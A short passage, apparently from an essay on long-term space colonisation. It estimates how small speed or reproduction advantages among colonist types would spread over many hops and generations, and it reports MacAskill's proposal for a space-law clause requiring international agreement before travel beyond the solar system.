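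Colonists whose generations last 100 years could make about 10,000 hops in the next million years. The random delays assumed earlier would hide the smallest differences in speed, but an advantage of about 0.14% would stand out after that many hops. If settlers instead flew directly to other galaxies and needed only three generations, a type that started at 10% of the population would need an advantage of 108% per generation to reach half.

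MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to resources there. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance, because the people who write space law consider very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely. It would have to take effect before the first launches, since nobody could catch a group that left at close to the speed of light.
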